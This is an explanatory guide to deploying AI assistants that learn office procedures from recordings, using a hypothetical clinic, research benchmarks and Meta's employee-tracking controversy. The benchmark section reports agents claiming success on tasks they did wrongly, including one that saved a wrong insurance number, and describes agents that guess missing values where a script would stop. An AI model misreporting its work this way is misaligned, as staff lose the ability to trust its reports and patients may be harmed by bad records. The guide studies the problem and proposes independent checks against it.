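# Introducing AI assistants that automate office workflows, and managing the risks as their scope widens

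## What these assistants do and how their role grows

A workflow assistant is an AI system that learns a repetitive computer procedure from staff and carries it out in the organisation's own software. Examples include filing an expense, downloading the same report every Monday, and copying a new address from a form into a customer's record. Someone demonstrates the task, and the assistant turns the demonstration into a reusable procedure, then does some or all of the clicking and typing. Organisations usually begin with minor tasks, but later they tend to give the assistant more work and more access, and to check it less.

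In a hypothetical clinic group, clerks make 400 updates to patient records each working day, mostly new addresses, phone numbers and insurers. At six minutes each, the updates take 40 hours a day, the work of about five full-time clerks. Over a 20-day month, that adds up to 8,000 updates and 800 hours. The group would understandably want help with this, but it might also be nervous, since a doctor or a billing office will later act on what the records say.

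### From demonstration to procedure

The work runs in a cycle: observe the staff, derive a procedure, execute it, correct it.

Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, a help page for its Claude assistant, describes the most direct way for an assistant to observe a task. A clerk starts a recording on a Mac and does the task as usual, for up to about ten minutes. Claude receives the screen video, clicks, typing and the clerk's voice. Anthropic advises people to talk while they work to explain what the screen cannot show, such as why they skip a step. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes much the same feature for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office tasks.

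Assistants can also observe work all day. Until the user pauses it, OpenAI's *Chronicle* captures the screen in the background and turns the images into memories for Codex. *Log2Plan* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used a third method, collecting 21 hours of mouse, keyboard and window event logs over three weeks.

Lee and colleagues' paper is useful because it explains in detail how to derive tasks from raw logs. Raw logs are too literal to reuse because the same intention leaves different traces depending on captions and timing. The system therefore first applies matching rules that translate stretches of raw events into 19 standard ones, such as "Text Input" or "Switch Focus". A language model, GPT-4o, then groups these into tasks, each with a place, an action, a title and a one-sentence description. When a user types a command, the system looks up similar past tasks and drafts a plan,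 but it waits until just before acting to fit each step to the current screen. To rename a paper, for example, it clicks the matching file, presses F2, types the new name and presses Enter. The plan also marks whether a person has to do each step by hand. Lee and colleagues report success above 60% on long sequences of tasks, but the design is of more interest than the score because GPT-4o is now several generations old.

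Anthropic's product turns the recording into a proposed "skill", a set of written instructions that Claude can consult later. The clerk can read the proposed skill and then save or dismiss it. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead.

The assistant then tries the task on a new case, and the user corrects whatever went wrong. Punto Informatico's *Come insegnare a ChatGPT con la registrazione dello schermo*, an Italian guide to ChatGPT's recording feature, has users mark the points that the software misread and add rules for decisions that nobody could infer from watching. Its sample instructions for calendar invitations require final human approval because two contacts may share a name. A correction changes every later run, so it deserves as careful a review as the first version.

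### What happens when a form changes

People use "automation" for at least three different technologies, and the differences become clear when the software they operate changes. Suppose the clinic's supplier redesigns the contact-details form. The Save button moves down the page, and a new compulsory field, "preferred contact method", appears where the button used to be.

A recorded macro replays clicks and keystrokes. Cypher (1991), in *Eager*, pointed out that such a macro stores only the location of a click, so it stops working once someone moves the icon. On the clinic's new form, the macro clicks where the Save button used to be, hits the new field instead, and may well move on to the next patient without saving.

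Robotic process automation (RPA) uses a script that operates software through its ordinary screens, following rules for what to do in each situation. *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional RPA as efficient to run, expensive to write and maintain, and brittle when layouts change. How brittle it is depends on how the script finds things on the screen. A command to click at a fixed position fails just as a macro does, but a command to find the editable field with the text "password", and to stop with an error if there is none, still works if the field moves. At the clinic, a script of the second kind finds the Save button in its new place and presses it, but the form rejects the update because the compulsory field is empty. If the script checks for a successful save, it halts. Somebody then has to edit it, but staff at least know that the update failed.

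An AI agent reads the screen, chooses an action, checks the result and then chooses the next action. It can find the Save button and the new field, but no clerk has demonstrated what belongs in that field. The agent may stop and ask, or it may enter "phone" because the record contains a phone number. In the second case, the update goes through and looks correct but could be wrong. The flexibility that makes agents attractive also means they sometimes guess where a less flexible program would stop.

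Agents are also expensive to run, because they call a language model at every step. Chen and colleagues measured this cost on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 task types in 20 phone apps, and tested a way to reduce it. In their system, an agent works through a few examples of a task. A second component rewrites each action so that it refers to a button's text or type instead of its position, and a third writes a program from the result. The system then runs the program on the sample tasks. If the program fails, the agent takes over from that point, and the system uses the repair in the next version of the code.

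| Method, all using GPT-5 | Tasks completed | Minutes per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing every step | 74.1% | 8.57 | 142,500 |
| Generated program alone | 70.7% | 2.72 | 6,200 |
| Program, with the agent as fallback | 75.9% | 4.35 | 30,600 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that suppliers count to meter use of a model.) The combined method completed only about two more tasks out of 116 than the plain agent, which is too small a difference to rely on. The test also used GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, and phone apps rather than a patient-record system, so the completion rates are weak evidence of what an office would see today. The cost gap should last better, since it comes from not calling the model at every click.

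A product described as an "AI agent" may not use an agent for routine work. An agent may write a script once, and the script may then run thousands of times. The clinic should find out whether it is buying an agent or a script to do the routine work, because the two go wrong in different ways.

### Where the idea came from

Software that learns office chores by watching people do them is older than the web. Researchers called this programming by example or programming by demonstration. One well-documented example is Eager, which Allen Cypher built at Apple. It ran in HyperCard, an Apple program for building stacks of linked cards, and monitored everything the user did there. When Eager detected a repetition, it displayed an icon and highlighted in green what it predicted the user would select next. If the user did something else, Eager revised its program. Once satisfied, the user clicked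 the icon and Eager finished the task.

Cypher gave seven people three tasks each with no explanation. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17. All seven were uncomfortable when it took over, so Cypher added backup copies and a mode that paused for confirmation before each action. Yet three of the seven had clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without following the green predictions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people can be uncomfortable handing over control and still do it without checking.

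Cypher also noted that users can learn only so much by watching the predictions, which show the program's next step but not when it will stop. A user who expects the program to delete every document in a folder could find it deleting every document on the disk.

Two years later, *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), from the MIT Media Lab, described email and calendar agents that learned over weeks or months. The agent stored each situation together with what the user did in it. When a new message or invitation arrived, the agent looked up the most similar stored situations and computed a confidence level, which was high when there were many close matches and they agreed on the same action. The user set two thresholds for each type of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered a suggestion; above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept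 a list of what it had done. A user could therefore require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

In tests on several months' worth of scheduling problems, seven such agents came to have high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of their wrong ones. The tests used simulated users, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning. Pattie Maes described the principle behind the design in a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University: "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time." She argued that people accept an agent more readily when they delegate to it gradually, because they have time to learn how it behaves and get comfortable with it. Whether gradual delegation also keeps errors out of the work is a separate question, which tests on simulated calendars cannot settle.

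Businesses meanwhile automated repetitive screen work with scripts, an approach called robotic process automation (RPA). Language models later made automation more flexible, first by matching typed commands to descriptions of an app's buttons and then by reading screenshots directly. Learning from a demonstration is now in use again, as a commercial feature. Sood (2026) reported in *Forget prompts* in July that Anthropic had begun rolling out "Teach Claude a skill" to subscribers.

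These launches show that the tools are on sale, but not how many offices use them. Anthropic offers recording on its Pro, Max and Team plans but not on Enterprise, so an individual clerk or a small team could start using it before a central IT department has considered it.

### Five stages of authority

How much an assistant may do without a person can be set at five levels, or stages. At the clinic they would look like this:

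1. Observe. The assistant records how clerks make updates and drafts a procedure. It changes nothing.
2. Suggest. It shows the clerk what it would enter, and the clerk does the entering.
3. Act after approval. It prepares the whole update and writes it to the record only when a clerk agrees.
4. Act with sampled review. It writes updates by itself, and a person checks a portion of them.
5. Act without routine review. Nobody checks individual cases as a matter of course. People look when a complaint, an alarm or an audit gives them a reason to.

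The early systems already had most of these. Eager's green highlights were suggestions, and in its pausing mode it acted after approval. With the "do-it" threshold, a system went straight from suggesting to acting alone, with a list that the user could read or ignore. Only sampled review was missing, perhaps because it makes little sense for one person's inbox. It is better suited to large volumes of work. If the clinic's assistant handled all 400 daily updates and a clerk checked one in twenty, the clerk would check 20 a day and nobody would look at the other 380.

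Each task has its own stage, as it had its own thresholds in Maes and Kozierok's work, so an assistant can be at different stages for different tasks. For example, it might change phone numbers with only a sample of the changes reviewed, but only suggest changes of insurer.

### Five ways scope grows

An assistant's scope is everything it may affect: the types and volume of tasks, the systems, the permissions, and the actions it may take without review. Moving up a stage is only one way to widen it. In the table, the clinic starts with a small scope, and each later row changes one thing from that starting point (a dash means no change).

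| | Updates a day | Task types | Systems | Permissions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | Addresses | Patient records | Edit contact details | Act after approval |
| More cases | 200 | – | – | – | – |
| More task types | – | Addresses and phone numbers | – | – | – |
| More systems | – | – | Patient records and billing | – | – |
| Wider permissions | – | – | – | Edit contact details and merge duplicate records | – |
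| Less review | – | – | – | – | Act with sampled review |

Wider permissions are the easiest of these to overlook. On most days an assistant has no reason to merge patient records, so one that can merge them behaves exactly like one that cannot. An assistant that works through a clerk's login may have such permissions from the first day because the clerk has them.

An assistant's role can grow without a formal decision. On Anthropic's Team plan, an organisation can share one clerk's skill with everybody, so the number of cases rises although the skill stays the same. Anthropic also notes that Claude can use several skills together automatically, and Log2Plan could assemble workflows that appeared in no single logged session. An assistant taught two tasks separately may therefore carry out a combination that no clerk demonstrated. It may also use more systems, since a skill recorded in Codex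 can draw on connected plugins as well as the screen.

Each of these changes may be small, but several can add up to a large one. Yet in every row of the table except the last, the clinic's manager could truthfully say that a clerk still approves every update.

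## Recording the work and defining a correct result

A clerk can approve updates sensibly only if the clinic has decided what a correct update is. A recording shows only how one clerk did the job on one morning, so someone still has to write down which result is correct and what the assistant must leave alone.

### From clicks to a procedure

Suppose a clerk changes a patient's address while a recorder runs. The patient's paper form lies on her desk. She types the patient number into the search box, opens the record, replaces the address and saves.

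The recorder needs to log the user's mouse and keyboard events and capture the screen as each one happens. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder from Microsoft that takes screenshots just before and just after each action, and marks the position of any click on the picture. Ordinary screen videos and online tutorials are easier to find, but Li and colleagues found most of them unusable because they lack the user's keystrokes or do not match them precisely to what was on screen.

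The software then merges raw events into steps. The recorder in *AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats two clicks within 0.35 seconds and four pixels of each other as a double click, and holding the button for half a second as a long press. It records a gap of more than 0.8 seconds as a separate "wait" step. At the clinic, the clerk may have spent that gap checking the patient's identity by comparing the date of birth on the form with the one on screen, but the recording would show only a wait.

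If the recorder runs all day, the log also contains emails, phone calls and an update that the clerk stopped before lunch and finished afterwards. Finding the repeated tasks in such a log is called task mining, and it includes the grouping that Lee and colleagues gave to a language model. A short, deliberate recording avoids the need for this because the clerk decides where the task starts and ends.

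People also do the same task in different ways. One clerk searches by patient number, another by surname, and a third opens the record from the appointment list. The software should treat these as variants of one task. But someone who reaches the address through the billing screen may be correcting an invoice, which is a different task with a similar trace. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models grouped and labelled millions of traces and cut the human sorters' workload by over 60%. They also note that such models handle rare transitions between steps poorly, which matters because a clerk who takes an unusual route often has a reason for it.

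Somebody then has to choose which variant the assistant will follow. Frequency of use is a poor guide. Most clerks might search by surname because it is quick, even though searching by patient number is much less likely to bring up the wrong person.

The next step is to find the fields that change. The software can do this by comparing several recordings. The patient number and address differ each time, while the "Contact details" tab stays the same. The comparison goes wrong if the recordings are too alike. For example, if every recorded patient lives in the same town, the town looks like a fixed part of the procedure.

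With a single recording, Song and colleagues' system has nothing to compare, so it guesses which typed text can vary. The guess is based on whether the text looks free-form, whether the user pressed a submit key afterwards, and whether it was the last thing typed. A reviewer then confirms which text can safely vary. Song and colleagues advise keeping search terms fixed, because a different search result changes the screen and the system may no longer find its next target. That is reasonable for sending messages in a chat window, but at the clinic the patient number is itself a search term, so keeping it fixed would produce a procedure that works reliably but only updates one patient.

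Finally, the software writes the steps out. Li and colleagues found it useful to include the expected effect of each step, for example that clicking the Start icon should open the Start menu. A model can then compare the screen before and after the step, and retry if nothing happened. Small failures add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence works only about 82% of the time (0.99^20).

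Li and colleagues tried this on 20 computer tasks that three leading open-source agents had all failed. With one human demonstration per task, their system completed 12. Without its checking and recovery components, it completed eight. The sample is small and the underlying model, GPT-4o, is old, but the result suggests that a good demonstration can help an agent with tasks it would otherwise fail, and that checking each step also helps.

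### What the recording leaves out

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) lists what a screen video may show poorly or not at all: keyboard shortcuts, typing outside the visible area, messages that flash past, quick actions, and assumptions that experts don't say aloud. A keystroke log captures the shortcuts, but not a phone call to a patient or a glance at the signature on a paper form.

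Rare exceptions are harder still. Suppose one update in 200 concerns a patient whose address the clinic must keep confidential, perhaps because of a violent former partner. At 400 updates a day, the clinic handles two of these daily on average. Ten updates recorded at random would include no such case about 95% of the time, and 100 would include none about 61% of the time. Asking an experienced clerk when she would refuse to make a change is likely to be a quicker way to find exceptions than recording more of the ordinary work.

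A recording also shows choices without their reasons. Suppose a form gives two addresses and the clerk enters the second because she knows the first is a student's term-time flat and term has ended. An assistant could easily infer that the second address is always the right one.

Clerks also use workarounds. If the clinic's software rejects foreign postcodes, for example, they may have learned to enter 00000 and put the real postcode in the notes. Anyone at the clinic can interpret this, but an assistant may copy the zeros without the note, or keep entering them after the supplier has fixed the software.

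An assistant can learn a bad habit in the same way. If the software warns of a possible duplicate patient so often that clerks dismiss the message without reading it, every recording will include a click on "Ignore", and the assistant cannot tell that the click was careless. Li and colleagues designed their agent to follow the demonstrated path strictly, which they consider an advantage. They give the example of a user who can place an online order only in Firefox, because that browser holds the saved login. In a clinic, however, doing the work through one clerk's saved login could itself be the bad habit.

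Talking while recording, as Anthropic advises, should recover some of the reasons. The clinic could also have two clerks record the same task separately and then explain every difference. Song and colleagues require a reviewer to confirm why each step exists, and to have the task recorded again if the capture is wrong. Their reviewer may be another AI agent, which could check that the steps match the screenshots but would probably not know that the duplicate warning matters. Recognizing that takes someone who knows the work and did not make the recording.

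### A task contract for one update

A task contract is a written statement of a task's starting state, correct end state, permitted and forbidden changes, and checks. It describes the result, so it stays useful when the procedure changes. A contract for a change of address at the clinic might read as follows.

| Part | Change one patient's home address |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Patient number, date of birth and new address, all from the patient's form |
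| Starting state | The form carries a signature. The patient number and date of birth match exactly one active record. Nobody else is editing that record. |
| Correct end state | The record holds the new address exactly as the form gives it. The old address is in the address history with today's date. The form's status is "processed". |
| Permitted changes | The address, the address history and the "last edited" stamp in this record; the status of this form |
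| Forbidden changes | Any other field in this record, including phone, insurer and preferred contact method; any other patient's record, including relatives at the same address; creating, merging or deleting records; sending letters |
| Stop and ask a clerk | No record matches, or more than one does; the record has a confidentiality flag; a duplicate warning appears; the software demands information that is not on the form |
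| Checks after success | Read the saved record again and compare every character of the address with the form. Compare the patient database before and after: one record differs, and only in permitted fields. |
| Checks after failure | The patient database is the same as before, and the form is still waiting |

The clinic itself has to think of the entries for the row of forbidden changes, because a recording of a successful update contains none of them. The row includes relatives because some software offers to apply a new address to the whole household, and a helpful clerk might have accepted that offer during the recording.

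The contract also covers the supplier's redesigned form: when an agent meets the new compulsory field, it has to stop and ask.

The two rows of checks compare stored data and do not rely on the assistant's report. If the clinic's supplier does not allow access to the database, staff can reopen the record and read it. Doing so catches a wrong address but would miss an accidental change to someone else's record.

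### How well recorded instructions work

LegacyWorld directly tests this division between procedure and contract. Reintjes and colleagues assembled 28 Windows tasks, each with a contract. Some involve patient records, such as adding a patient or updating a phone number in DSWin, a program for dental practices. Others involve payroll, reports, or simple reference jobs such as saving a file in Notepad. Domain experts or operational staff confirmed that 18 are representative of real work.

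Six AI agents attempted every task once under each of two conditions, for a total of 336 runs. In one condition, they received step-by-step instructions that people had written with expert help. In the other, they received unedited instructions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a single screen recording of an expert doing the task correctly. The contract was the same in both conditions. Each run began in a fresh virtual Windows machine and could last up to 15 minutes. A program then compared the state of the machine with the contract, regardless of what the agent had reported.

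The study sorts runs into four classes:

- Valid success: the agent reports completion, and the result is right.
- Invalid success: the agent reports completion, but the result or the stored data is wrong.
- Valid failure: the agent does not complete the task and leaves no unwanted lasting changes.
- Invalid failure: the agent does not complete the task and leaves unwanted changes behind.

Atomicity is the share of runs that end in a valid success or a valid failure. The table gives the study's percentages as numbers of tasks out of 28.

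| Agent | Instructions from | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experts | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| | Recording | 14 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Experts | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| | Recording | 15 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Experts | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| | Recording | 13 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Experts | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
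| | Recording | 7 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Experts | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| | Recording | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Experts | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| | Recording | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 78.6% valid success (22 tasks) with expert instructions to 50.0% (14 tasks) with recorded ones. Its unsafe outcomes, the invalid successes and invalid failures together, stayed at 10.7% (three tasks). Sonnet, Haiku and Kimi followed the same pattern. Each completed five to seven fewer tasks with recorded instructions, and almost all of those tasks became failures that did no damage. This is somewhat encouraging, but the clinic would get less finished work for the same amount of repair.

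GPT-5.4 had perfect atomicity but completed only one of 28 tasks (3.6%). An assistant that never damages a record because it hardly ever finishes an update is of little use to a clinic, so an office needs both figures. The low score may be partly due to how well the model worked with the testing software, and Reintjes and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of models.

Invalid successes are the most troublesome class because the agent's report gives staff no reason to check the result. In one run, an agent had to add a new patient in DSWin. It reported success and returned a record with plausible personal and insurance details, but the database held the insurance number 4212505 instead of the 1234567890 that the contract called for. A clerk glancing at the record might well accept a seven-digit number, which is why a character-by-character comparison is useful here. Across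 the Opus runs with expert instructions, three of the 25 reported successes were wrong.

The study has several limits. It used only one run per task, so it cannot show how much an agent's results vary from day to day, and a single task changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. All the runs took place on isolated machines, without live systems or real patients. The programs could detect only changes in the files, database rows and screens that they monitored. Newer agents now exist.

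The recordings in LegacyWorld were videos with highlighted clicks and no separate log of keystrokes, so a product that also captures typing and speech might produce better instructions. But the agents received a finished contract and the varying inputs in both conditions, so an office that expects a recording to supply those as well is attempting something harder than LegacyWorld tested. This evidence suggests using a recording as a first draft of the procedure for an expert to correct. Testing would then determine how many cases the clinic should run.

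### Consent, confidential screens and the fear of replacement

At the clinic, the recorder's screenshots would show patients' names, birth dates and insurers, and anything else the clerk has open. The clerks may also wonder why the clinic wants the recordings.

Both concerns became acute at Meta in 2026. Its Model Capability Initiative (MCI) collected data on staff activity to train general AI models in how people use computers. A clinic's workflow assistant has the much narrower purpose of learning one office's procedures, but it raises some of the same consent problems.

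Reuters first reported in April, from an internal memo, that Meta was installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a designated list of apps and websites (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). The memo told staff they could help just by doing their daily work.

Meta argued that models that operate computers need real examples of people doing so, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. It promised to safeguard sensitive content and use the data only for training. According to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, Meta also said that managers had no access to the data and that it would not affect performance reviews. Employers already monitor work devices for other reasons, and Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee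 keystroke data for agentic AI model training* notes that Meta's staff agree to this when they join. In the United States, companies generally need only tell employees about such monitoring, as TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* explains, while European rules are much stricter.

Critics objected first to the lack of choice. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, telling staff that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". The approved apps included Gmail, and he advised worried employees to avoid personal email on work computers. Employees who agreed to device monitoring when they joined the company gave only weak consent to a training programme that did not yet exist.

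Staff also disputed how carefully Meta had checked the plan. The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* says employees who asked about privacy reviews did not receive any completed ones. Bosworth said the project had completed a review. Both could be true if nobody showed staff the review.

Staff had some reason to fear replacement. Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. In the week of the Reuters report, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compared MCI to Taylorism, the practice of breaking skilled work into measured motions so that managers could standardise it and give it to lower-paid workers. This explains why staff connected the layoffs to the recordings, though it doesn't prove that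 the layoffs depended on them.

People outside the programme also had a complaint. In late May, Reuters reported on internal documents showing that MCI gathered data from more than 200 apps and websites and captured messages that European employees exchanged with US colleagues (The Next Web, 2026). NOYB, a privacy group in Vienna, objects that Meta collected workplace chats for communication and employment, and that training a model on them is incompatible with that purpose (Allwork.Space, *Metas AI click tracking tool collects more employee data than initially disclosed*, 2026). Meta told the Irish regulator that European employees' data was outside the tool's "primary purpose". It also said that it had notified staff outside the US and mitigated the privacy risks, according to Engadget's *Meta's employee mouse tracking program could reportedly violate EU privacy laws*.

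In early June, after more than 1,500 employees had signed the petition, Meta gave employees a button to pause tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) adds that some staff could request exemptions. Later that month, Meta halted the programme. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that an engineer had discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. By mid-September, the programme was still on hold and the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta said that participation would be optional if MCI returned, but had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

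Meta's assurances mostly covered how it would use the data, and they did not prevent the wrong people from having access to it. The clinic has more at stake because its patients, like Meta's European employees, would appear in the recording without having agreed to it. The safest course is to record as little as possible. A clerk can close everything else and record the task in a training copy of the software with an invented patient. She should control when the recorder starts and stops, and be able to watch the result and delete it before it leaves her computer. Invented patients have tidy records, so the clinic would need to stage awkward cases, such as a confidential address or two people with the same name.

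The clinic should also tell staff in writing what the recordings are for, who can see them, when it will delete them, and that managers will not use them to judge anyone's speed. It should be equally plain about jobs. The updates take up the work of about five clerks, and few of them will believe a manager who says that nothing will change. If the clinic plans to move people to other work, or to keep some of them on updates to retain their knowledge, it should say so before the first recording. If it plans to cut posts, it should expect less help with the contract, because clerks who think they are training their replacements have little reason to explain details such as what the zeros in the postcode field mean.

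## Choosing the first tasks

Writing a task contract takes time, so the clinic has to start with a few tasks. Most organisations start with something minor, which can mean low value (the task takes little staff time or skill) or low consequence (a wrong result does little harm). People often assume that one implies the other.

### Simple typing with serious consequences

A clerk can record a patient's allergy in a few minutes without medical training, but errors in this task led NHS England (2025) to issue a national safety alert. Staff were recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Some systems classify penicillin as a drug group and leave it out of searches by drug name, so typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine. Others list drugs and groups together alphabetically, which puts penicillamine above penicillin.

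*Patient death from penicillin allergy error triggers records review* (Wilkinson, 2025) reports that a three-year review found 315 incidents of this mix-up. In one, a nursing home resident died after receiving penicillin for an infection. The others caused low or no harm, which NHS England attributes to the work of healthcare staff. Choosing a drug from a list is no harder than entering a phone number, but a doctor may later rely on that entry when prescribing.

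A task that is easy to hand over can still have serious consequences if it goes wrong. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), AI models rated how much of each of 18,796 workplace tasks an agent could take over. They rated only 2.4% as fully delegable. Clerical support workers had by far the largest share of these, because their tasks are digital, have a clear goal and end with somebody else accepting the result. Recording a phone number and recording an allergy both fit that description, but a mistake in the allergy could do much more harm. The models also rated only written descriptions of the tasks, so the ratings don't show how well an agent would do the work.

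### Six tests for a first task

The clinic can compare candidate tasks by how much harm a wrong result would do, whether staff could undo it, how soon an error would become apparent, how many cases there are, how much other work depends on the result, and what access the assistant needs.

To judge how much harm an error could do, the clinic has to ask who uses the information. A wrong phone number usually means a missed reminder, but it could delay treatment if a doctor is trying to reach the patient about an urgent test result. The clinic could have clerks handle the patients who are waiting for such results and still give the assistant most of the work.

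*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues for stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or emailing someone outside the organisation, than on drafting an email or flagging a database entry. The difficult cases are edits that staff can still undo after the consequences have become permanent. A clerk can correct an allergy field in seconds, but a patient may already have been given penicillin because of the error. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible. However, Claude rated each action in isolation, so an edit to a record could count as reversible regardless of what happened next.

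Companies can treat a task as reversible when some of its effects can't be undone. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, includes a case study of Dayos, which sells automation software. Dayos scored its own IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically oversee each step. An agent now handles the 60% with the lowest risk without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Scoring tasks before automating them is sensible, but the first group includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, IT can change it back, but the impostor may already have copied files. Dayos has the user confirm each proposed action, but an impostor would confirm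 it too.

Some errors also take longer to notice than others. Someone will notice a wrong phone number the next time they call it, but a wrong allergy may stay in the record for years until a doctor prescribes the drug. A missing allergy is even harder to notice, because a record without allergies looks normal and nobody has a reason to question it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Coroner issues warning after fatal penicillin treatment* describes a patient who died in December 2024. Her hospital admission records showed no known drug allergies, although her family doctor's record listed penicillin.

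A high-volume first task repays the cost of setting up the assistant and produces evidence quickly, but one misunderstanding can spoil hundreds of records. A good compromise is to start with a small portion of a high-volume task, such as the 40 address changes a day that the clinic began with.

An error spreads further when more work depends on the result. A wrong phone number may affect only reminders and billing, but a wrong allergy entry affects every later prescription. NHS England warns that record sharing can spread a wrong entry from one care provider across the health system.

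Access is the test most likely to rule out a task that otherwise looks harmless. To change a phone number through the ordinary screens, an assistant may have to open the whole patient record, including diagnoses. IMDA points out that an agent operating a computer can do anything a person could do on it. Even reading has risks. On Anthropic's risk scale from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patient records scored 4.4, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously scored 2.2. The clinic should therefore ask its supplier for a login that can see and edit only contact details.

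### Working out the expected loss

The clinic can combine several of these tests in one formula:

Expected monthly loss = N × e × [d × cost of repair + (1 − d) × cost of harm]

N is the number of cases a month, e is the share that go wrong, and d is the share of those errors that somebody catches in time. If somebody catches an error in time, the only loss is the work of repairing it; otherwise, the loss is whatever harm the error does.

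Suppose that 6,000 of the clinic's monthly updates are phone numbers and that clerks also copy 300 allergy entries from patients' forms. All the figures here are invented.

| | Phone numbers | Allergy entries |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a month (N) | 6,000 | 300 |
| Error rate (e) | 1% | 1% |
| Errors a month | 60 | 3 |
| Share caught in time (d) | 90% | 50% |
| Cost of repairs, at $5 each | 54 × $5 = $270 | 1.5 × $5 = $7.50 |
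| Cost of harm from the rest | 6 × $50 = $300 | 1.5 × $20,000 = $30,000 |
| Expected monthly loss | $570 | About $30,000 |

Both tasks are routine typing, and the allergy entries produce a twentieth as many errors, yet they cost more than 50 times as much.

The allergies also offer much less to gain. At six minutes each, the phone numbers take 600 hours a month and the allergies take 30. If an hour of a clerk's time costs $25, an assistant could save at most $15,000 a month on phone numbers and $750 on allergies.

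Clerks make mistakes too, so the clinic should count against the assistant only the errors it makes beyond theirs. Each extra allergy error costs about $10,000 on average, so the $750 saving would disappear if the assistant made one more error than the clerks every 13 months. With phone numbers, it could make nearly 1,600 extra errors a month before the saving disappeared. No clinic should accept that many, which suggests that the $50 estimate leaves out something important, such as patients' confidence in the clinic.

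The answer depends heavily on d. If the clinic could catch 99% of allergy errors in time, the expected loss would fall to about $615, close to that for the phone numbers. But somebody would have to check the entries, which would take up some of the time the assistant saves. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that careful monitoring of high-consequence tasks can cost so much that a person becomes the cheaper choice.

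Managers will have to estimate e and d before they have much evidence, and they may be too optimistic. The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a repair term much like the one above, combining the chance that the AI errs, a factor for detection and the cost of redoing the work. In one extension, the worker uses a believed success rate to decide how much to rely on the AI, but the quality of the work depends on the true rate. Similarly, a manager who enters too low an error rate into the clinic's formula will underestimate the loss.

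An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose that one missed allergy error in 500 leads to a death that costs the clinic $10 million, and that the others do no harm. The average cost per missed error is still $20,000. But at 1.5 missed errors a month, the clinic would wait about 28 years on average for the first death. Until then, every month would seem to confirm that the assistant was safe, so the clinic should not estimate the cost of harm from its own experience alone. The NHS review could find the pattern because it covered a whole country.

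### Whether the task needs an assistant

A task can pass all six tests and still be a poor use of an assistant if there is a simpler way to do it.

Sometimes the clinic can eliminate the task. If clerks retype phone numbers into the billing system only because it does not share data with the patient records, connecting the two would end the retyping. Patients could also change their own numbers online. They would make some typing errors, but they know the correct number.

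Fixing the form is often better than automating its use. An assistant that searches for "penicill" in the faulty allergy screen gets the same single suggestion as a clerk, and may well accept it. If the supplier makes penicillin appear in the search, everyone who uses the screen benefits. But such fixes can be slow. Patient Safety Learning notes that the problem is not specific to one electronic system, and in its alert NHS England gave providers a year, until 20 November 2026, to complete the necessary actions.

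An ordinary script works well when the information always arrives in the same layout. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* (2012), a program extracted numbers from 100 structured reports of lung-function tests with perfectly reproducible results. Manual double entry of the same data produced six errors in 1,100 data points. Two were wrong patient record numbers, which can put one person's results in another person's file. The researchers then used the program on tens of thousands of records with little extra effort. The clinic could do much the same with phone numbers from an online form.

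That leaves the assistant with the requests that arrive as emails, letters or notes of phone calls, where a script has no fixed layout to follow. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that an organisation justify an agent in writing before it builds one. A strong candidate meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can reliably set out the steps in advance.
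- The work involves free text or ambiguous information.
- The agent has to act in other systems as well as produce text.
- Someone can check progress before harm occurs.
- The organisation can limit the damage.
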